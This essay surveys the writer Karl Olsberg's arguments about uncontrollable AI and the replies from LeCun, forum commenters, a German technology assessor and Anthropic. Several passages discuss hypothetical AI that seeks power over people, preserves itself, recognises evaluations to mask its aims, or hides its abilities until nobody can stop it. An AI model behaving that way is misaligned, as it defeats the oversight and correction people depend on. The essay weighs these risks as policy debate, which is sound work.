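Later in 2023 LeCun argued on Twitter that intelligence has nothing to do with the wish to dominate. He wrote that humans have that drive because they evolved as a hierarchical social species, and that orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. He added that most people have no problem leading others who are smarter than they are, as Maggie Harrison Dupré reported in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. On this view, we will design AI to be like a brilliant adviser who doesn't want the boss's job.

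Olsberg replied that an AI needs no drive to dominate. Once it has a goal and people are in the way, he argued, it will try to prevail over them, because power is an instrumental goal. He said that as chief executive of several companies he had never wanted to dominate anyone, only to achieve what he had promised the shareholders. As for the brilliant adviser, he remarked that dictators often start out as advisers.

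This deals with LeCun's point about drives, but not with his prediction that engineers will design AI to be docile. Olsberg replies that nobody knows how to do this. LeCun didn't explain how, so his prediction is largely unsupported.

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a better version of LeCun's argument: physicists don't run the world, and companies train AI for tasks like coding, which have little to do with how people become powerful. Olsberg had already granted that money, connections and the trust of others matter in a struggle for power, but he expected AI to make up for lacking them with other advantages. Mythos 5's skill at hacking, however, gave it no authority over anybody, and Friendlyface's usefulness looks like a more plausible route to power.

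Olsberg agreed with LeCun that we should not be stupid enough to create something we can't control, and called this our only hope. But he wasn't sure he trusted humanity, "including Meta", to avoid doing so.

### True, but weak evidence

One LessWrong reader accepted the orthogonality thesis about intelligence and goals, but thought it too weak to be much use in judging the risk. Olsberg first replied that anyone who makes this objection would have to prove that an AI obsessed with paperclips can't exist. This missed the point, because the reader agreed that it could exist and wanted to know how likely it was. If a newspaper warned that a computer with seemingly impossible powers was possible in principle and could wipe us out, we would learn almost nothing about how likely that was.

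Olsberg then conceded that the thesis alone "doesn't say anything about x-risks". He used it more narrowly, to rebut the claim, which he attributed to both LeCun and Mitchell, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be good for us because it would understand what we want. He wrote that it might understand and not care, just as we know why evolution gave us a sex drive and use contraception anyway. The reader agreed that the thesis was a good reply to that claim.

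A second commenter pointed out that an AI that understands us might also care about us. Many possible minds would be hostile to us, but developers don't pick one at random. Olsberg answered that humans could survive in only a tiny share of all possible worlds, so developers have to aim very precisely. He borrowed a comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, that you can't land on Mars just by pointing a rocket at it and launching. That's true, but engineers also correct a rocket's course on the way, so the comparison is frightening only if nobody can correct the AI after launch.

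The first reader objected in a similar way to Olsberg's claim that instrumental goals are "a logical necessity for any rational agent". The reader quoted an analysis of an imaginary agent with randomly chosen desires. Such an agent is somewhat more likely to pick options that leave it with more choices later, but the effect may be small. Similarly, people asked to name a number up to a billion prefer round ones, but hardly anybody says 500 million.

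An agent that prefers to have further choices isn't always trying to preserve itself. In one example, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Olsberg objected that the safe option was "de facto suicide", since an AI that can't make any more decisions is effectively dead. His objection holds for an AI that still has something to do, but an AI that has already secured its goal loses nothing when the game ends.

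### When is optimism a good idea?

In late 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope launched an initiative called AI Optimism and argued that AI is easy to control. Olsberg responded in *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)* (2023), but he left their technical arguments to better-qualified people. He wrote instead about when optimism is a sound attitude, and defined optimism as giving good outcomes more weight than their expected value justifies, and bad ones less.

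By that definition he had been an optimist all his life. Nobody wanted his first three books, but the fourth became a bestseller. He founded four companies, none of them very successful, and guessed that about 80% of his time had gone into failures. He could bear these failures because he never risked his life or took on large debts. He thinks racing towards AGI is more like eating an unknown mushroom and optimistically hoping it is safe, which would be foolish. The profits would mostly go to people who are already rich, and the possible loss is the future of humanity.

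Belrose replied that she and Pope used the word to mean a belief that alignment is easy. Olsberg accepted that they might, but suspected that the attitude influences the belief, as it had whenever he convinced himself that a new company would work. Another commenter asked whether he would demand as many caveats from pessimists. Olsberg admitted that he might be too cautious, but thought that with AI this was the better mistake to make.

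His advice about mushrooms is sensible, but we eat mushrooms from the supermarket because somebody has checked them. Belrose and Pope say, in effect, that they have done the same for AI. Olsberg's post doesn't answer the central question of whether they are right.

A commenter on *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose* did take it up, and saw reasonable hope that people could keep AI aligned step by step as it gets smarter, but would not put the risk of failure below 1% without a concrete proposal. Belrose and Pope could meet that objection by offering one, but they would mainly have to change the name to meet Olsberg's.

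### Can anyone test more than a persona?

In a post from 2024 or 2025, *Can we ever ensure AI alignment if we can only test AI personas?*, Olsberg returned to the problem of MegaAI's safety team. He argued that someone who chats with Claude or ChatGPT is talking to a fictional character that the language model has selected from a nearly infinite number, so a test applies only to that character. He asked whether this makes it impossible in principle to align an AI smarter than humans with reasonable confidence.

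The most helpful answer came from a commenter who said we should care about which mask the model wears when it has a lot of power and nobody can check or stop it. Good behaviour in training can't establish which mask that will be, but other methods might, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Olsberg thanked the commenter but remained sceptical about interpretability.

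Another commenter pointed out that even a circuit that divides numbers has too many possible inputs to verify by testing alone. Intel turned to mathematical verification after a faulty division circuit in its Pentium chip cost the company about $475 million in the 1990s. Testing does have limits, but engineers are familiar with them and have sometimes found a way around them.

More recent work supports the modest version of Olsberg's point. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that language models are best thought of as actors or authors who can simulate many characters, and that users mainly interact with one of them, the Assistant. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (2026) proves that if a model can recognise when it is being evaluated, a finite number of behavioural tests can't determine its true aims, because several different sets of aims would produce the same results. The proof depends on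 explicit assumptions and covers only what evaluators can observe, so it does not show that alignment is impossible.

Olsberg is less convincing about what is behind the character. In comments on LessWrong, he compared Claude to a covert narcissist, who wants you to like him but doesn't care about you, and then to an alien who is nice because we would otherwise kill it. A reader objected that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that role. Olsberg replied that Claude's role changes with every prompt, and that users can talk it into playing bad characters.

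That is a fair answer, but it doesn't fit the alien. If the character changes with every prompt, the model may have no stable aims, whereas the alien has had them from the start and is waiting for its chance. These are different dangers, and Olsberg's examples are evidence only for the first.

### A father's love

In a post from around the autumn of 2025, Olsberg wrote that he has three sons and would give his life for any of them. He doesn't know exactly what their goals are, so his own can't be aligned with theirs in a strict sense, but he cares about their wellbeing and independence. He suggested that evolution has solved the alignment problem in this special case, though not reliably, since some parents neglect or abuse their children.

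Today's AIs learn from human ratings to be liked. Olsberg compared the result to a narcissistic mother who acts lovingly in public because people expect it. He argued that training that rewards behaviour is very unlikely to produce real care, and that we probably need a new kind of architecture, which he could not describe. He strongly opposes developing AGI until somebody has a proven solution.

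One commenter replied that newer models flatter their users less than older ones did, and that researchers can read a model's reasoning and examine its internal workings, which nobody can do with a narcissist. Olsberg considered flattery only a symptom and did not expect reading a model's reasoning to work for much longer. But he also weakened his argument by conceding that evolution produced parental love through a kind of reinforcement learning, though one that selected for survival and reproduction instead of judging behaviour. If so, blind selection can produce real care, and the open question is which kind of training would do it.

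The comparison also departs somewhat from his original worry about control. Small children do well if their parents are good, even though they can't correct their parents' decisions or stop them. An AI that loved us as parents love their children could still be uncontrollable in Olsberg's sense, and we would have to hope that it treated us well.

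## What does he want done, and how does he put it to a German public?

Olsberg wants AI companies to stop developing general AI until somebody understands it well enough to control it. He makes his case to Germans on a blog, KI-Risiken.de ("AI risks"), and on a YouTube channel, karlolsbergautor. He lists both on LessWrong, where he writes as von Wendt. The blog, which he had by early 2024, is for people who want to know more about the real risks, perhaps after reading *Virtua*. He describes the channel as "dedicated to AI existential risk". In one video he discusses a LessWrong post that he called one of the scariest he had read there, mainly because he hadn't expected such things to be happening already.

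He has also written a German book on the subject, with a chapter on how much time is left. In a comment signed von Wendt, he explained that he doesn't claim in the book that the danger will arrive soon, only that nobody can know it won't. He uses himself as an example, because he has known the field since the 1980s and its progress has still surprised him. In 2026 he was also due to argue that Germany underrates the risk, at a free public discussion hosted by the adult education centre in Berlin-Spandau, according to PulseAugur's *German discussion series to tackle AI existential risks*.

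Olsberg is less careful when he drafts advertising. He mocked up billboards in PowerPoint for a book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He wrote that superintelligence is close and "will kill everyone". He defended the wording by saying that advertisers rarely use "may" and "could", and that most laypeople would think of twenty years as close. He would rather have 20 people believe the danger is real and urgent than have 100 believe it is real but feel no urgency.

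Olsberg's use of "will" leaves out the condition that somebody has to build uncontrollable AI first. He thought this went without saying, but on a billboard it probably needs to be said. The book's claim that we can't rule out an early arrival better suits an *Aufklärer* (someone who informs or enlightens people), which is what Olsberg prefers to be called. Heil's word, "activist", is also reasonable, since Olsberg supports a moratorium and designs billboards.

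### Heil's objections

Olsberg sets out his position most fully in a March 2024 interview with Heil in the journal *TATuP* (Heil and von Wendt). The journal covers technology assessment, the study of how new technologies may affect society. Heil works in that field and pressed him on several points.

Olsberg said that the subject was already high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain, while hardly anyone in Germany took it seriously. Heil objected that technology assessors, the German Ethics Council and non-governmental organisations had all studied the risks of AI in depth. Olsberg replied that he had meant the existential risks of an uncontrollable AI, and Heil agreed that these got less attention. They hardly disagreed about the facts, and the remaining question was whether anyone should treat such a speculative possibility as urgent.

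Heil cited Sascha Lobo, a German writer on digital technology, who warns that AI companies have an interest in talking about speculative future risks because it distracts people from present ones. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, makes a similar argument. It says most 20th-century companies that faced unwelcome evidence and the threat of regulation sowed doubt, whereas the big AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks.

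Olsberg understood why people distrust Elon Musk or Sam Altman when they warn of catastrophe, because he thought both were doing everything they could to cause one. But more than 200 well-known scientists had signed a call in May 2023 to take the danger as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. Olsberg found it arrogant of Lobo to call such people "useful idiots", and wanted the public to debate arguments instead of motives.

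The signatures are a good answer to the suspicion that the warning is only a sales trick, though they don't show that the warning is correct. Lobo could also be right about the distraction, because a company may emphasize a real danger when doing so benefits it. But the company would benefit much less if politicians did what Olsberg wants and stopped it from developing its main product.

Heil also asked whether the current state of AI justified thought experiments like the paperclip one, or whether they were science fiction. Olsberg answered that his argument rests on theory, not on the technology. He cited the principal-agent problem from economics, which his comparison with hiring a builder illustrates. He added that even without being a superintelligent AI, he could take almost any goal Heil named and describe an extreme way of reaching it that would destroy humanity's future.

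This shows that novelists did not invent the problem of incomplete orders. Economists look for contracts, inspections and incentives that make it tolerable, rather than concluding that nobody should hire a builder. Olsberg objects that you can't take an AI to court. But you can sue the company that made it. His objection holds only if such remedies stop working once an AI is clever enough, and whether any AI is close to that point depends on the technology.

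### Do we need "universal geniuses"?

Heil said that if he took these fears seriously, the only way out seemed to be to give up developing AI altogether or regulate it extremely strictly. Olsberg disagreed. In the interview he called advanced AI extremely useful in many fields and named AlphaFold as his favourite example, although people could misuse it to develop biological weapons. He believes specialised systems like it could solve almost all scientific and social problems. He thinks we don't really need "universal geniuses" that can handle nearly any task and make long-term plans, although they are convenient and commercially attractive.

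He therefore wants companies to put their money and effort into specialised AI and to stop developing general AI, at least until we know how to control it. He argues that beyond some level of ability, nobody will be able to predict whether a general AI might become uncontrollable, and nobody knows where that level is. He also supports calls for a moratorium. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation, called for a pause of at least six months in the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause never happened. Olsberg welcomes anything that slows down what he calls a "race across a minefield" between the big companies.

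Finally, he demands research into the necessary and sufficient conditions for an AI to be uncontrollable. With the results, people could define "red lines" that nobody in their right mind would want to cross. This may be his most important demand, because without the research nobody would know when a moratorium could end.

On LessWrong, Olsberg asked someone who had called AGI a necessity what it could do that specialised AI and skilled human researchers couldn't do together. General models that carry out research themselves are now a partial answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a team of Claude agents that studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about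 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using computing power worth about $18,000. However, humans had chosen the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

AlphaFold solves one kind of problem extremely well, whereas the agents had to propose hypotheses, test them and share what they found. It is hard to see how anyone could have built a specialised system for that in advance, so we would lose more by giving up general AI than Olsberg suggested in 2024. He concedes on LessWrong that we would lose some ability to shape our future, but considers this far better than losing control. The experiment is also a new reason for him to worry, since an AI that can do AI research may speed up the development he wants to stop.

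Olsberg's line between general and specialised AI doesn't quite fit his own theory, in which an AI becomes dangerous when it makes long-term plans and includes itself in them. When Heil asked whether specialised systems could get out of control, one of Olsberg's examples was a military system that causes a world war, and such a system might be limited to warfare. A chatbot that can talk about anything but only answers one question at a time, on the other hand, makes no long-term plans. A red line at long-term planning would therefore suit his argument better than one at generality, though it might also rule out many of the agents that companies now sell.

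### A ministry pays for the question

In 2022 Olsberg complained that practically nothing was being done about uncontrollable AI, particularly in the EU, where he knew of no project on the risk. He wrote his essay partly to encourage research in Germany and the EU, beginning with a project to test his four hypotheses.

Germany soon had a project on much the same question. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, ran it from 2024 to 2025 under Heil, with funding from the Federal Ministry of Education and Research, according to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*. The team planned to study the literature and then conduct a Delphi survey, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. They would then interview experts to relate the results to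 Germany. The project's publications include the interview with Olsberg and the 2026 review that found most of the literature speculative.

ITAS also invited bids for an outside expert report, offering up to €70,000. In its call for proposals, *Existential risk of AI*, the institute asked what conditions would have to be met for an AI to escape control, and how far they had already been met. Olsberg had wanted much the same research for his red lines. The institute also asked whether instrumental goals are an assumption or follow necessarily from the structure of advanced AI. Olsberg's argument is weakest on this point, because he had written that they follow "automatically". The experts were also to assess possible technical countermeasures and to separate verified knowledge from well-founded assumptions and conjecture.

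Nothing suggests that Olsberg prompted the project. ITAS lists a talk on uncontrollable AI in Heidelberg in November 2023, before his interview appeared. But he had asked for somebody to check the argument, and people who did not share his conclusions did so with public money. The result was not encouraging for him, although a review of papers can't settle what future AI systems will do. A two-year project is also much less than the permanent German AI safety institute he considers necessary.

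### Can the AI Act prevent a loss of control?

In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose AI models as part of the AI Act. Heil summarised them in the interview. Companies whose models carry large systemic risks must evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, look for weaknesses, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. He asked whether these rules were enough to prevent a loss of control.

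Olsberg was glad that Germany had apparently failed to get foundation models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, exempted from the rules. But he doubted that the rules would achieve much, because nobody even begins to understand how a system like GPT-4 works or why it makes a particular decision. So a company can carry out every evaluation the law requires without knowing what its next model will do.

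That is a good reason not to rely on evaluations alone, but it applies less to the other duties. A company can report that its model has broken into a database even if it doesn't understand why, and regulators can then demand changes. This works as long as the first serious incidents are small enough to survive. A duty to report incidents would be of little use against an AI that hides its abilities until nobody can stop it.

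Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Olsberg would least want a gap there, because an AI could get out of control before its release.

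### Should Anthropic stop on its own?

In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing AI development. It reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, and warned that AI might eventually design its own successors without human help, which "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Fortune (2026) went further than Anthropic's wording, reporting that the company had advocated a pause if several leading labs in several countries agreed to stop too. Olsberg, in a LessWrong post signed von Wendt, also read the statement more strongly and took Anthropic to be arguing that a pause was needed.

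Anthropic thinks more time would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least careful developers catch up. The labs would therefore have to stop together, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. That is harder than checking on missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other purposes. Anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects that it would join such a pause if the others verifiably did the same. It argues that if it stopped alone, another company would take the lead and there would still be no wider process for deciding what to do.

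Olsberg replied in June 2026 that Anthropic had overlooked other effects a unilateral pause might have. He imagined the company stopping work on more capable models for three months and putting all its resources into safety. It would let outsiders verify this, declare that there was now a significant risk of accidentally creating an uncontrollable AI, and ask its rivals to join in. He thought this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose heads had both said roughly that they would stop if the others did. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies might refuse, but he didn't expect them to catch up much in three months. He admitted that this was highly speculative.

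Olsberg concluded that a single company can change politics by giving something up. His best evidence was Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Afterwards Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, called for a German AI safety institute, which Olsberg had always wanted but had thought unlikely.

One commenter answered that the Mythos decision had worked because the danger was specific, easy to understand and partly fixable, and that people would be less impressed if Anthropic paused over a vaguer worry and resumed three months later with little progress. Another thought a company could make such a gesture only once, and that a global pause was very unlikely to follow. Olsberg replied that there was nothing vague about losing control of an advanced AI, and that by the time anyone knew the details it would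 be too late. He agreed that a pause might achieve nothing, but said this was no excuse for not trying when nobody had a better idea.

He also argued that it hardly matters which company leads in AI. If a clever enough AI can solve alignment, any leader will use one for that, since no company wants to lose control. If the problem is really hard, it makes no difference which company causes the catastrophe. This leaves out the case Anthropic is presumably counting on, in which alignment is difficult enough that a careless company would fail but a careful one could succeed.

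Olsberg's proposed three-month pause is still better than Anthropic's reasoning suggests, because the company considered what would happen if it gave up the lead, and it might not lose the lead in three months. But if alignment is still unsolved by then, Olsberg's own argument implies that Anthropic must not start again, and the longer it waits, the more likely it is that a less careful company takes the lead.
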